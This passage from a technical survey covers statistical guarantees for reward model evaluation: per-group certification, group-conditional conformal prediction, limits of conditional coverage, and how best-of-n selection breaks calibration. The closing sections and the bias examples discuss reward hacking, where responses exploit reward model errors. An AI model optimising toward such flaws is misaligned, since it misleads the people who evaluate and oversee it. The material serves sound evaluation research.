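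Holm's method certifies at least as many groups as Bonferroni at the same δ. For each group, the evaluator computes the same binomial p-value as in Learn then Test, P(Bin(n_g, α) ≤ k_g), from the k_g errors in its n_g cases. The evaluator then sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with δ/m, the next with δ/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. Here is an example with four languages, α = 10% and δ = 0.05:

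| Language | Errors in 200 pairs | p-value | Holm's limit | Bonferroni upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8 | 0.0014 | 0.0125 | 8.3% |
| Spanish | 10 | 0.0081 | 0.0167 | 9.6% |
| Hindi | 11 | 0.0168 | 0.025 | 10.3% |
| Welsh | 12 | 0.0320 | 0.05 | 10.9% |

Bonferroni certifies English and Spanish, while Holm's method certifies all four groups. To see why Holm's method is valid, suppose m₀ of the m groups exceed the limit. Before it first certifies one of these, it can have certified at most m − m₀ others, so that group's p-value must be at most δ/m₀. The chance that any of the m₀ groups has such a small p-value is at most m₀ × δ/m₀ = δ. In its basic form, Holm's method only identifies which groups meet the limit chosen in advance, while Bonferroni also gives an upper bound for each group, including those that fail.

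A single claim that every group meets the limit needs no correction for the number of groups. Xiang and colleagues use this fact in their work on surgical videos. The evaluator tests each group at level δ and makes the claim only if all of them pass. If some group exceeds the limit, the evaluator makes the claim only if that group passes by luck, which happens with probability at most δ. For a 1% limit, 299 error-free cases per group are enough, however many groups there are.

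If one group fails, the evaluator can't make a single claim covering all of them. Suppose the true error rate is 0.1% in each of 20 groups. With 299 cases per group, the chance of seeing no errors in any group is about 0.25%. With 597 cases per group and the Bonferroni correction, the evaluator would certify 11 of the 20 groups on average. With 1,049 cases per group and up to five errors allowed in each, the evaluator would certify all 20 in a single claim about 98% of the time.

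### Certifying and flagging

A group that fails certification may still have a low error rate. With 200 pairs, a 10% limit on the error rate and a 5% chance of a wrong conclusion for a single group, the evaluator can certify the group if it has at most 12 errors. The evaluator needs at least 28 errors to show that the group's error rate is above 10%. With 13 to 27 errors, the data support neither conclusion.

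Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, apply different standards to certification and flagging. Certification establishes that a group's performance is good enough. Because a false certificate can lead to the use of a harmful model, they require all the bounds to hold at once with probability 1 − δ. Flagging identifies groups with bad performance, and a false flag usually leads only to an investigation. For flags they limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong.

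Their method for certification uses the bootstrap:

1. For each group, estimate the disparity, which is the group's average loss minus a target such as the population average.
2. Draw many new samples from the data with replacement, and estimate the disparities again in each.
3. In each new sample, find the group whose estimate rose the most, after scaling for group size, and record that rise.
4. Take the 1 − δ quantile of these maxima, scale it back for each group, and subtract it from the original estimate to get a lower bound. Upper bounds work the same way.

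Because the method resamples all groups together, it accounts for how much they overlap, which Bonferroni ignores. Cherian and Candès demonstrate it on 90% prediction intervals for simulated data with one input between 0 and 5. Their groups are all 1,275 ranges of the input with endpoints at multiples of 0.1. From 4,000 cases, they conclude with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 80.2% in every range of length 1 and at least 83.0% in every range of length 2.

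For flagging, they compute a p-value for each group and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. They tested this on COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, using data on 6,781 people grouped by combinations of race, sex and age. They looked for groups in which the share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk was at least five percentage points above average, and held the false discovery rate at 10%. The procedure flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, and among African-American defendants it traced the disparity to the younger ones.

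The results also depend on the choice of loss. Cherian and Candès certified with 90% confidence that, among defendants rated high-risk, African-American defendants were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white defendants. By that measure, a high-risk rating was no less accurate for African-American defendants, although many of them belonged to groups with too many false positives.

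Both guarantees are asymptotic, so they may not hold in small samples. In one simulation, the bounds were supposed to all hold in 90% of trials, but they all held in only 84% with 100 cases, 86% with 400 and 90.5% with 1,600. In another, the method issued at least one false certificate in 17% of trials with 400 cases, when the permitted rate was 10%. An evaluator who needs a guarantee at small sample sizes can use exact binomial bounds with the Bonferroni correction. For flags, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is valid at every sample size if the groups are disjoint and the p-values come from the exact binomial distribution with a fixed error limit.

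Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, replace the bootstrap with a likelihood calculation. To test a proposed set of disparities between groups, they give each case a probability weight, keeping the weights as even as possible while making the weighted data match those disparities. If the weights have to be very uneven, the proposed disparities fit the data badly. The test statistic follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, so this guarantee is asymptotic too. In simulations with 2,000 cases and two groups, their 95% confidence regions contained the true disparities 94.8% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the bootstrap. A faster version cut the computing time for one set of simulations from 50 minutes to about two seconds.

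But their certificate is much weaker than a bound. They issue it when the test fails to find a disparity, so a small sample makes it easier to get. If a group's true error rate is 15% and the target is 10%, a test of this kind at the 5% level would certify the group in about 79% of samples of 50 cases, but in under 1% of samples of 1,000. The method's confidence region is more useful for certification, because an evaluator can check whether all the disparities in it are small enough to tolerate.

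### Intervals with coverage in every group

Besides measuring a reward model's errors in each group, an evaluator can adjust prediction intervals so that each group gets the promised coverage. For disjoint groups, the simplest way is to run split conformal prediction separately in each group, which is called Mondrian conformal prediction. The rank argument then applies within each group.

Calibrating each group separately leaves fewer calibration cases per group, which makes coverage less predictable. With 50 cases in each of 20 groups, a given group's coverage falls below 85% in about 11% of samples, and at least one group's does in about 91%.

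Separate calibration gives a response in both the Welsh group and the medical group two intervals, with no rule for choosing between them. Barber, Candès and colleagues proposed using the widest of the intervals for the response's groups. Every response then gets an interval at least as wide as each of its groups requires, so no group's coverage falls short on average. The drawback is that intervals can be wider for responses that belong to more groups.

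Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022), in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, add up adjustments instead. Their method, BatchGCP, reports the score plus or minus

f(x) = f₀(x) + (sum of λ_g over the groups that contain x),

where f₀ is a starting width. If f₀ is 0.8 and the adjustments are 0.4 for Welsh and −0.1 for cooking, a Welsh response about cooking gets a half-width of 1.1. BatchGCP chooses the adjustments that minimise the average pinball loss on the calibration misfits e:

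(1 − α)(e − f) if e > f, and α(f − e) otherwise.

This works because a small increase in λ_g lowers the loss by 1 − α per unit for each case in group g that the intervals miss, and raises it by α per unit for each case they cover. At the minimum the two effects cancel, so the intervals miss a share α of the group's cases. This holds for every group at once, even when groups overlap. If BatchGCP had access to the true distribution, coverage would be exactly 1 − α in every group, but it uses a sample, and the fitted adjustments partly follow the sample's noise.

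Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, correct for this by including the new case in the fit:

1. Pick a possible rating for the new response and compute its misfit.
2. Minimise the pinball loss over the n calibration cases and the new one together.
3. Keep the rating if its misfit is at most the fitted half-width for the new response.
4. Repeat for all possible ratings. An efficient algorithm avoids trying them one by one.

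When the true rating is used, the fit treats all n + 1 cases alike. The balance holds across them up to a small error that can only raise coverage, and the new case is equally likely to be any of them, so coverage cannot fall short on average. This method requires a new calculation for every response, while BatchGCP fits its adjustments only once.

Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, also fit one regression for all future cases, but they prove a faster rate than BatchGCP's and allow groups that depend on the label as well as the prompt. The table compares the guarantees for d groups, n calibration cases and a group with share p of the population. The upper limits in the first and last rows assume no ties among the misfits.

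| Method | Coverage in the group | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Separate calibration (disjoint groups) | Between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n_g + 1) | Average over calibration samples |
| Widest interval | At least 1 − α | Average over calibration samples |
| BatchGCP | 1 − α, with an error of order [(d ln n + ln(1/δ)) / (np²)]^(1/4) | With probability 1 − δ |
| Kandinsky | 1 − α, with an error of order (√(d/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n)) / p | With probability 1 − δ |
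| Gibbs and colleagues | Between 1 − α and 1 − α + d/((n + 1)p) | Average over calibration samples |

BatchGCP's guarantee also requires independent draws and a smooth distribution of misfits. Because of the fourth root, halving the error takes about 16 times as many cases. Halving the Kandinsky bound takes only about four times as many, but the bound is still very loose. With 10,000 calibration cases, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the δ term alone allows an error of 53 percentage points for a group with a 5% share. The lower limit on coverage from Gibbs and colleagues doesn't depend on the number of groups, but the upper limit does. With 20 groups and a 5% share, the upper limit allows up to two percentage points of extra coverage at n = 20,000 and is above 100% at n = 2,000. A randomised version of their method has coverage of exactly 1 − α on average.

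The methods perform much better in experiments than these bounds suggest. Jung, Noarov and colleagues simulated 20 overlapping groups with different amounts of noise and calibrated on 15,000 cases. BatchGCP came very close to 90% coverage in every group. A single threshold covered too few cases in the noisy groups, and the widest-interval method covered too many in nearly all groups. The methods ranked the same way when predicting income from California census data. Gibbs and colleagues tested ordinary quantile regression, the kind BatchGCP uses, with only 10 to 20 cases per fitted adjustment. Its coverage was clearly too low, while the coverage of their own method stayed close to the target.

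An evaluator with enough labels can fit the adjustments with BatchGCP on one sample, count the misses in each group on a second sample, and report Bonferroni-corrected binomial bounds. These bounds hold at every sample size, whichever method produced the intervals.

### Risk control for other losses

Zhang, Roth and Zhang (2024), in *Fair Risk Control*, extend this kind of adjustment to other losses, such as the share of relevant pixels that an image model misses. For a reward model used as a filter, the method would look for a cut-off t(x) that depends on the prompt. Let v be the loss at that cut-off minus the limit α. The goal is

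E[v × 1(x is in g)] ≤ γ for every group g,

where γ is a small tolerance. The algorithm looks for a group that violates this condition, shifts the cut-off slightly for that group's members, and repeats until no group violates it. Under smoothness conditions, each shift reduces a measure of total error by at least a fixed amount, so the algorithm stops after a number of steps of order 1/γ². The finite-sample version uses new data for each step, and its guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ.

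The guarantee is weak for small groups. The left-hand side equals p_g(R_g − α), so the condition ensures only that R_g ≤ α + γ/p_g. With γ = 0.01, a group that makes up half the population can exceed the limit α by two percentage points, and a group that makes up 1% can exceed it by 100 points. Limiting the smaller group's excess to one point requires γ = 0.0001. Because the total sample size grows roughly in proportion to 1/γ⁴, this would take about 100 million times as many cases.

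Resende, Graziadei and colleagues (2026), in *ReCIRC*, take a different approach that doesn't require a list of groups. A single cut-off can be strict enough for easy cases and too lenient for hard ones. ReCIRC therefore gives all cases the same target risk and lets the cut-off vary:

1. On one part of the labelled data, train a model to predict the loss for each input at each cut-off.
2. For a risk budget a, give each input the most lenient cut-off at which its predicted loss is at most a.
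3. On separate calibration data, use conformal risk control to choose the largest budget that keeps the average loss within α.

The average guarantee holds at every sample size even if the predictions in step 1 are useless. If the model underestimates the loss on a particular input, the risk for that input can exceed the budget by up to that amount. Nobody knows that error exactly, so ReCIRC doesn't certify any group.

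Resende and colleagues compared ReCIRC with a single cut-off and with AA-CRC, an earlier method that learns how the cut-off should depend on the input. The table shows the average loss in the worst group for the five real datasets, with a target of 10%. They defined most of the groups by how hard the cases were to predict.

| Task | Single cut-off | AA-CRC | ReCIRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding polyps in images | 39.4% | 11.5% | 10.9% |
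| Labelling texts by topic | 17.2% | 14.1% | 11.4% |
| Recognising letters | 28.6% | 19.4% | 18.5% |
| Predicting medical insurance costs | 20.2% | 20.6% | 12.8% |
| Predicting superconductor temperatures | 14.6% | 13.7% | 13.3% |

The highest of several measured rates tends to overestimate the true risk, so 10.9% for polyps is compatible with a true risk near 10% in every group. The letter task has a different problem. Every prediction must include at least one letter, which keeps the risk on easy images below the target. The calibration step then raises the budget until the average risk reaches 10%, and the added risk falls on the hard images.

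Making risk more even across groups sometimes requires much larger predictions. The area that the model marked as polyp grew by 45%, and the average number of topic labels rose from 5 to 15. But in the letter and insurance tasks, the predictions became smaller. The experiments did not include a reward model, but the method would suit a filter whose joint error rate varies between topics. A developer could use ReCIRC to set the cut-offs and then certify each topic with a binomial bound on new data.

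### Groups that are invisible in use

Some groups can be identified only after people have labelled the cases. For example, pairs on which annotators disagree cannot be recognised in deployment, so a method that sets a separate cut-off for each group cannot be applied to them. Xiang and colleagues faced this problem with the disputed surgical videos described earlier, which only one of three experts judged safe. Standard calibration limited false approvals to 10% on average, but on the test set it wrongly approved 8 of the 39 disputed videos, or 21%.

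They show that a better model does not solve this. In their theory, a panel of experts drawn at random from a larger pool labels each video. Among all rules with the same average rate of false approvals, the rule that approves the most safe videos also wrongly approves the most disputed ones. Disputed videos look more like safe ones than clearly unsafe videos do, so an accurate model concentrates its permitted errors on them. For example, if the average rate stays at 10% and the rate for clearly unsafe videos falls from 6% to 3%, the rate for disputed videos rises from 21% to 29%. Filtering responses with a reward model would involve the same trade-off for responses that a minority of annotators find acceptable.

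They solve this by using one cut-off for all videos but testing it separately in each group of calibration videos, where the votes are known. They use fixed-sequence testing, and a cut-off passes only if every group's p-value is at most δ. All the limits then hold simultaneously with probability 1 − δ, and in deployment nobody needs to know which videos experts would dispute. This reduced wrong approvals of disputed test videos from 8 to 2, but the share of safe videos approved in time fell from 35% to 10%. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that videos from the same hospital are not independent, so the theorem does not strictly cover the system they tested.

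Kandinsky conformal prediction is another option if a classifier can estimate the probability that a case belongs to the group. It can treat these probabilities as partial memberships, so a user who is 70% likely to be a Welsh speaker counts as 0.7 of one. The coverage guarantee applies to the real group if the probabilities are correct given the prompt and the label. Otherwise, it applies to a population weighted by the classifier's estimates.

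### New mixtures of the same groups

Bounds for each group remain useful when the groups' shares of traffic change. If disjoint groups make up the whole population and group g has a new share q_g, then

R_new = Σ_g q_g R_g ≤ Σ_g q_g U_g,

where U_g is the upper bound for group g. When all the bounds hold at once, this inequality holds for every possible set of shares, so the evaluator needs no further correction and no new labels.

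In the example with four languages, suppose traffic is 50% English, 20% Spanish, 20% Hindi and 10% Welsh. The Bonferroni bounds then give an overall limit of 9.2%. If English and Welsh swap shares, the limit rises to 10.3%, and it cannot exceed 10.9% for any mixture of the four languages. The same formula gives an overall bound from a stratified sample, whose raw error rate is weighted by the evaluator's sampling plan instead of by traffic.

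Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024) note in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* that prediction intervals with coverage within each group also have coverage for any mixture of the groups. The method from Gibbs and colleagues also allows groups to overlap. It keeps its coverage when each case's chance of appearing is multiplied by a sum of group adjustments, such as one for Welsh plus one for medicine.

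A developer who only needs coverage for one known mixture of groups doesn't need coverage in every group. For this purpose, Bhattacharyya and Barber weight each calibration case from group g by q_g/n_g, the group's share of the mixture divided by its number of calibration cases, and take the 1 − α quantile of the weighted misfits. If a sample contains 500 English and 500 Welsh cases but Welsh makes up 1% of traffic, each English case gets 99 times the weight of a Welsh one. The method doesn't require knowing a new case's group. It also works with few cases per group if there are many groups, although its guaranteed coverage is slightly below 1 − α.

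These results hold only if behaviour within each group stays the same. If Welsh speakers start asking about medicine instead of cooking, the reward model's error rate in Welsh can exceed its bound even if Welsh's share of traffic doesn't change. Dividing Welsh into topics before sampling would protect against that particular change, but each new group needs several hundred labels of its own to certify a 1% limit.

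## Group guarantees that no method can give

A guarantee for a group does not rule out high error rates in parts of that group. A reward model with a certified error rate below 10% on Welsh prompts might still misrank every Welsh pair about farming. Splitting groups into smaller ones approaches a guarantee for each individual prompt, which no useful method can provide without assumptions about the data.

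### Coverage for each case

Let x be a case, meaning a prompt with its response or pair of responses, and let C(x) be the prediction set for it. Conditional coverage requires

P(C(x) contains the label | the case is x) ≥ 1 − α

for every possible distribution and for all x except a set with probability zero. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, and Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that only useless methods achieve this when no single case has positive probability, as with continuous measurements. In Vovk's version, an interval for ratings on an unlimited scale is infinitely long with probability at least 1 − α. If there are finitely many possible labels, the set includes each of them with probability at least 1 − α. At α = 0.1, a set for ratings from 1 to 5 must contain at least 4.5 of the five ratings on average.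 An evaluator can match that without any data by reporting all five ratings 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

A finite sample can't rule out a failure at a point it doesn't contain. The theorems don't strictly apply to prompts and responses, because any particular text has some positive probability, but the argument still works for rare texts. Suppose a preference pair x has probability p and the method calibrates on n cases. Consider a second distribution that differs only in that people always choose A in case x. Under this second distribution, the set for x must contain A with probability at least 1 − α. The two distributions produce the same samples unless x turns up, which happens with probability at most np. Under the original distribution, the set therefore contains A with probability at least 1 − α − np. The same is true of B, so the set contains both with probability at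 least 1 − 2(α + np). With α = 0.1, n = 1,000 and p equal to one in a million, this is 79.8%, however accurate the reward model is.

The same problem affects any upper bound on the reward model's error rate for each pair that must hold with probability 1 − δ. If a pair is rare enough that the sample almost never contains it, the sample usually can't rule out that the reward model always gets that pair wrong. For a pair with probability p and a sample of n independent draws, the bound must therefore be 100% with probability at least 1 − δ − np.

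Vovk's exception is a case that occurs often, such as when thousands of users send the same prompt and receive the same response. An evaluator can then collect many ratings of that response and calibrate on them alone. Classical regression can also give an interval for each x, because it assumes a model that connects the cases, such as a straight line with normal errors. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (Vovk, 2024) argues that without such a model, treating the observed x values as fixed, as the statistician Ronald Fisher did, makes prediction impossible.

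### Coverage for every large group

A weaker requirement ignores small groups. Barber and colleagues, who proposed the widest-interval method for overlapping groups, asked for coverage in every group above a minimum share of the population. Let p_min be that share, which they call δ. The requirement is

P(C(x) contains the label | x is in G) ≥ 1 − α for every distribution and every set G with probability at least p_min.

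A stricter overall coverage level also limits the miss rate in groups that nobody has named. For any set of cases G, the miss rate in G is at most the overall miss rate divided by G's share of all cases. If that share is at least p_min, an overall miss rate of at most α · p_min keeps the miss rate in G at or below α. For α = 0.05 and p_min = 0.1, the evaluator needs 99.5% overall coverage.

Split conformal prediction needs at least 199 calibration cases to give a finite interval at 99.5% coverage, compared with 19 at 95%. The higher coverage level also raises the share of pairs with the answer "both" from 80% to 98% for the reward model in the earlier example, which ranks 75% of pairs correctly and has uninformative margins.

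Barber and colleagues proved that essentially nothing does better. Let L(1 − a) be the shortest average length that intervals with overall coverage 1 − a can have when the evaluator knows the true distribution. If no single case has positive probability, any method that meets the requirement has an average length of at least

the minimum over c between 0 and 1 of [(1 − α) / (1 − cα)] · L(1 − c · α · p_min).

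At c = 1 this is the length for 99.5% coverage. When c is smaller, a method can use even wider intervals but sometimes report an empty set. This can reduce the average length only slightly, because the fraction in front is never below 1 − α, so the average is always at least 95% of L(99.5%).

Suppose the rating errors are normal with the same spread for every response. Ordinary 95% intervals then cover 95% of ratings in every group. The minimum in the theorem is at c = 1, and any method that meets the requirement still has intervals at least 43% wider on average than the ordinary ones. The extra width is needed because the method's guarantee must also hold for distributions in which some group does much worse.

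The data can't rule out such a group for error rates either. When no pair occurs twice, a sample can't distinguish random choices from fixed ones. If a reward model misranks 12% of the sample, there may be a group with a 12% share and a 100% error rate, and a claim about every possible group has to allow for it. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) points out that anyone could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the people it misclassified.

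### Limited classes of groups

Limiting which sets count as groups avoids this problem. Lei and Wasserman divide the possible cases into small cells and require coverage in each cell. This is possible because a cell with positive probability can contain many calibration cases. The widest-interval method gives valid coverage at every sample size for any class of groups fixed in advance, but if the class is too rich, its intervals are as wide as before.

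Barber and colleagues measure the richness of a class of groups by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points for which the groups can pick out every possible subset. Groups of the form "responses longer than t words" have VC dimension 1, because any group that contains a response also contains all longer ones. Ranges of length have dimension 2, because a range that contains a short and a long response also contains those in between. A class can therefore be simple even if it contains infinitely many groups. For groups on one side of a flat boundary in d-dimensional space, the dimension is d + 1.

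If the evaluator has n labelled cases, two results apply:

- **Too rich.** If almost every set of 2n + 2 points has all its subsets picked out by some group, no method beats the stricter overall level. This result covers methods that need only exchangeable data, as conformal prediction does. For methods that also use independence, Barber and colleagues could prove it only when the dimension is far above n².
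- **Simple enough.** If the VC dimension is well below p_min · n / (log n)², the widest-interval method comes close to the intervals that it would give if the evaluator knew the true distribution.

With 10,000 calibration cases and p_min = 0.1, the second limit is about 12, so a few measurable features are manageable. Many systems represent a text as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. Flat boundaries in a 4,096-dimensional embedding have VC dimension 4,097. This class is too rich with 2,047 or fewer labelled cases, and about 11 million are needed just to bring the second limit up to 4,097. The theorem's constants are also unspecified, so it does not give an exact sample size. These results don't settle what is possible between the two limits.

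Even with a simple class, the widest-interval method can be too cautious. Deng, Ardeshir and Hsu (2023), in *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning*, avoid this for a finite list of overlapping groups. They build a set predictor for each group and combine these predictors with a learning algorithm. Each group's miss rate exceeds its target by an amount that grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups. The guarantee does not limit the size of the sets.

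### Finding the worst group

A class of groups can be simple enough to learn about from a modest sample but too large to search. The main example is groups defined by combinations of attributes. Checking one attribute at a time can miss errors concentrated in a combination. Suppose half of all pairs are Welsh and half English, and half of each are long. If the reward model misranks 20% of long Welsh pairs, 20% of short English pairs and no others, its error rate is 10% for Welsh, English, long and short pairs. Kearns and colleagues call the equivalent problem in classification "fairness gerrymandering".

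Twenty yes-or-no attributes define about a million groups if each group consists of the cases that have a given subset of the attributes. The table shows how many error-free cases each group needs to bound its error rate at 1%, using the Bonferroni correction with δ = 0.05.

| Attributes | Groups | Error-free cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 988 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,678 |
| 60 | About 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 4,437 |

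Increasing the number of attributes from 20 to 60 less than triples the number of labels needed per group. But a computer that checked a billion groups per second would need more than 36 years to check every group defined by 60 attributes.

Kearns and colleagues show that a clever algorithm can't always avoid this. They prove that auditing a class of groups is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule in the class that beats guessing whenever some rule in the class does so by a clear margin. If a group has an unusually high error rate, membership in it helps predict misrankings. Conversely, a rule that predicts misrankings defines a group with an unusual error rate. They prove the equivalence for yes-or-no decisions that are positive half the time, so with rarer errors the evaluator would have to give each error more weight. Under standard assumptions in complexity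 theory, no algorithm can solve the problem in a reasonable time for every distribution, even when the groups are defined by combinations of attributes or by flat boundaries.

This is a worst-case result, and ordinary machine learning often succeeds at problems that are hard in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues used fast regression algorithms to search for unfairly treated groups in data on communities and crime, with 18 protected attributes. An evaluator could similarly train a classifier to predict where a reward model goes wrong. If the search finds a group with a high error rate, the evaluator can confirm the problem by collecting new labels from that group and computing a binomial bound. If the search finds no such group, it may have missed one, so the result does not bound the worst group's error rate.

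### Failures that nobody named

For reward models, these results mean that evaluators have to name the groups, or choose a limited class of them, before looking at the evaluation labels. A failure in a group outside that class can go undetected. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a realistic example, in which reward models favour the writing styles of some families of language models, and warns that this can push training towards familiar phrasing instead of quality. It also notes that some biases may not be visible without careful measurement.

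Suppose one writing style occurs in 5% of pairs in every language and topic, and the reward model misranks 80% of those pairs because it overrates the style. If it misranks 6.3% of the other pairs, its error rate is 10% in every language and topic. With enough labels, each of those groups would receive a correct certificate that its error rate is below 12%, but none of the certificates would show the high error rate on that style.

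Evaluators can search for such failures before they certify anything. *RewardExplainer* (2026) sampled 50 response pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B and generated possible explanations for the model's preferences. It then filtered and combined these into six candidate biases, including preferences for redundant elaboration and for polished or prestigious language. Fine-tuning on data built from such biases improved three reward models on two tests of bias.

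This kind of search can suggest groups to test, but it gives no bound on what it missed. A style that occurs in 3% of pairs has a 22% chance of being absent from 50 random pairs. Once the evaluator has a candidate, such as responses with redundant elaboration, they can define it as a named group, draw a new sample from it, and compute a bound for it.

### Guarantees for most cases

The impossibility results still allow weaker guarantees, the simplest of which excludes a small share of cases. If overall coverage is 1 − α, Markov's inequality implies that at least a share 1 − q of cases have conditional coverage of at least 1 − α/q. Colombo (2026) derives this bound in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* and points out that it holds for any valid conformal method. With 99.5% overall coverage, at least 90% of cases have at least 95% coverage. With 95% overall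 coverage, the bound ensures only that at least half of the cases have at least 90% coverage.

The bound is consistent with the impossibility results because it doesn't identify the badly covered cases and becomes uninformative as q approaches zero. Colombo also gives a tighter version that depends on how much coverage varies between cases. Computing this version from data requires an estimate of coverage with a known maximum error at every case, which a finite sample can't provide for cases it doesn't contain.

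Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, limit something between the average miss rate and the worst one. Let a be the miss rate at a randomly chosen case. Overall coverage limits the average of a, and conditional coverage would limit its maximum. The Lᵏ norm lies in between, and limiting it to α means

(E[aᵏ])^(1/k) ≤ α, which implies P(a ≥ ε) ≤ (α/ε)ᵏ.

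For α = 0.1, at most 50% of cases can have a miss rate of 20% or more when k = 1, at most 25% when k = 2, and at most 12.5% when k = 3.

An evaluator can control this norm for individual cases at k = 2 if each case has two independent labels, because the chance that the set misses both is a². Lee and Ren cite earlier work that does this with repeated labels. For a reward model, the evaluator can get these labels by asking two people to rate each response, which makes this one of the more practical ways to strengthen a guarantee.

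With one label per case, Lee and Ren replace individual cases with neighbourhoods, such as all responses within a certain distance of a given one. For k = 2, the method works as follows:

1. Choose a distribution over neighbourhoods. Split the calibration cases into pairs and draw a neighbourhood for each pair.
2. Keep the pairs with both cases inside their neighbourhood, and give more weight to smaller neighbourhoods.
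3. Find the narrowest intervals for which the weighted share of pairs with two misses, plus a correction for sample size, is at most α².

The guarantee holds for any distribution and sample size if the cases are independent, but the limit applies to an average over randomly drawn neighbourhoods and calibration samples. If the miss rate is 40% in one neighbourhood out of 20 and zero elsewhere, the L² norm is about 0.09, within the limit of 0.1. An overrated style could easily be in that neighbourhood. The method also needs a lot of data. If each neighbourhood contains a tenth of the population and α = 0.1, the correction alone makes the intervals infinite with fewer than about 20,000 calibration cases. Lee and Ren tested the method in simulations and on measurements of abalone, not on preference data.

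Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*, keep the goal of coverage at each x and add assumptions instead. They require independent cases, a misfit score that converges to a fixed target as the data grow, little change in the score when one case changes, and smooth distributions of the score at each x. The difference between the coverage at x and 1 − α is then at most a constant times the sum of three errors:

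- **Score estimation**, the difference between the learned score and its target.
- **Calibration**, the error from setting the threshold with a finite sample.
- **Mismatch**, the difference between the threshold that x needs and the one that the method would use even with unlimited data.

In conformalised quantile regression, the mismatch disappears if the predicted quantiles converge to the true ones. UARM's conditional theorem depends on a similar assumption. Other methods give more weight to calibration cases near x. Up to logarithmic factors, their error is of order 1/√(nhᵈ) + h, where h is the width of the neighbourhood and d is the number of dimensions. Narrowing the neighbourhood excludes cases unlike x but leaves fewer cases to use. With the best choice of h, halving the error takes 2^(d+2) times as many cases. That is 16 times as many in two dimensions and 4,096 times as many in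 ten, and text embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions or more.

The inequality holds at every sample size, but an evaluator can't use it to calculate coverage for a particular response because the constant and the error of the learned score are unknown. It is more useful for choosing between methods. Min and colleagues select the score whose coverage appears to vary least with x, using a rule that treats the calibration cases and the new case alike. The selected method therefore keeps its marginal guarantee even if the smoothness and convergence assumptions are all wrong.

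## When responses are trained or selected to score highly

Best-of-n selection and policy training both favour responses that the reward model overrates, so users see a higher proportion of these than a calibration sample from the original policy contains. The responses users see are therefore not exchangeable with the calibration sample, and a guarantee computed from that sample no longer covers them.

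The effect is large even when the reward model only adds independent, normally distributed errors to the true quality. Suppose quality is also normally distributed across responses to a prompt, and both quality and error have a standard deviation of 1. For ordinary responses, the score plus or minus 1.645 covers the true quality 90% of the time. The highest-scoring of 64 responses scores about 3.3 points above the mean, but on average half of that lead is error, so the same interval covers its true quality only about half the time. That response is still about 1.7 points better than an ordinary one, so selection can improve the responses while invalidating the intervals.

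### How far best-of-n can raise a bad-response rate

Suppose people would call a share p of the policy's responses bad. Best-of-n can return a bad response only if at least one of the n responses is bad, so

P(the winner is bad) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np.

This also holds when p varies between prompts and we use its average, because 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is concave in p. The bound holds for any reward model. If p is the same for every prompt, the middle expression is exact for a reward model that scores every bad response above every good one.

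An evaluator who labels 1,000 random responses and finds none bad can certify, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.3% of responses are bad. The table shows what bound this gives after selection, and how many clean responses the evaluator would need to certify a 1% bound for the selected responses.

| n | n × 0.3% | Limit from 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ | Clean responses needed to certify 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
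| 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 299 |
| 4 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1,193 |
| 16 | 4.8% | 4.7% | 4,770 |
| 64 | 19% | 17% | 19,077 |
| 256 | 77% | 54% | 76,307 |

Labelling only the winners takes far less human work. The evaluator runs best-of-64 on 299 random prompts, so the policy writes 19,136 responses, but people judge only the 299 winners. If none is bad, the ordinary binomial bound certifies a bad-response rate of at most 1% among winners. The bound holds as long as the developer fixes the policy, the reward model and n before drawing the prompts.

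The factor n also applies to prediction intervals, since a miss is another kind of bad outcome for a single response. To keep the miss rate among best-of-64 winners at 10%, an evaluator who calibrates on ordinary responses must aim for a miss rate of 10%/64, or about 0.16%. That takes at least 639 calibration cases and gives very wide intervals.

### When a larger n starts to do harm

The factor n describes the worst case. What happens in practice depends on the quality of the highest-scoring responses. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the average quality of best-of-n as

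V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du,

where u is a response's score percentile among all responses to the prompt, written as a number from 0 to 1, and Q(u) is the average quality at that percentile. The factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ is the likelihood ratio between best-of-n and the ordinary policy, and it never exceeds n. At n = 64, about 47% of winners come from the top 1% of scores. A random sample of 1,000 labelled responses contains only about ten from that region, so an average over the sample hardly depends on them.

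If quality never falls as the score rises, a larger n never hurts. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, argue that as n grows, the true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once, either rising and then falling (the usual picture of reward hacking) or falling and then rising.

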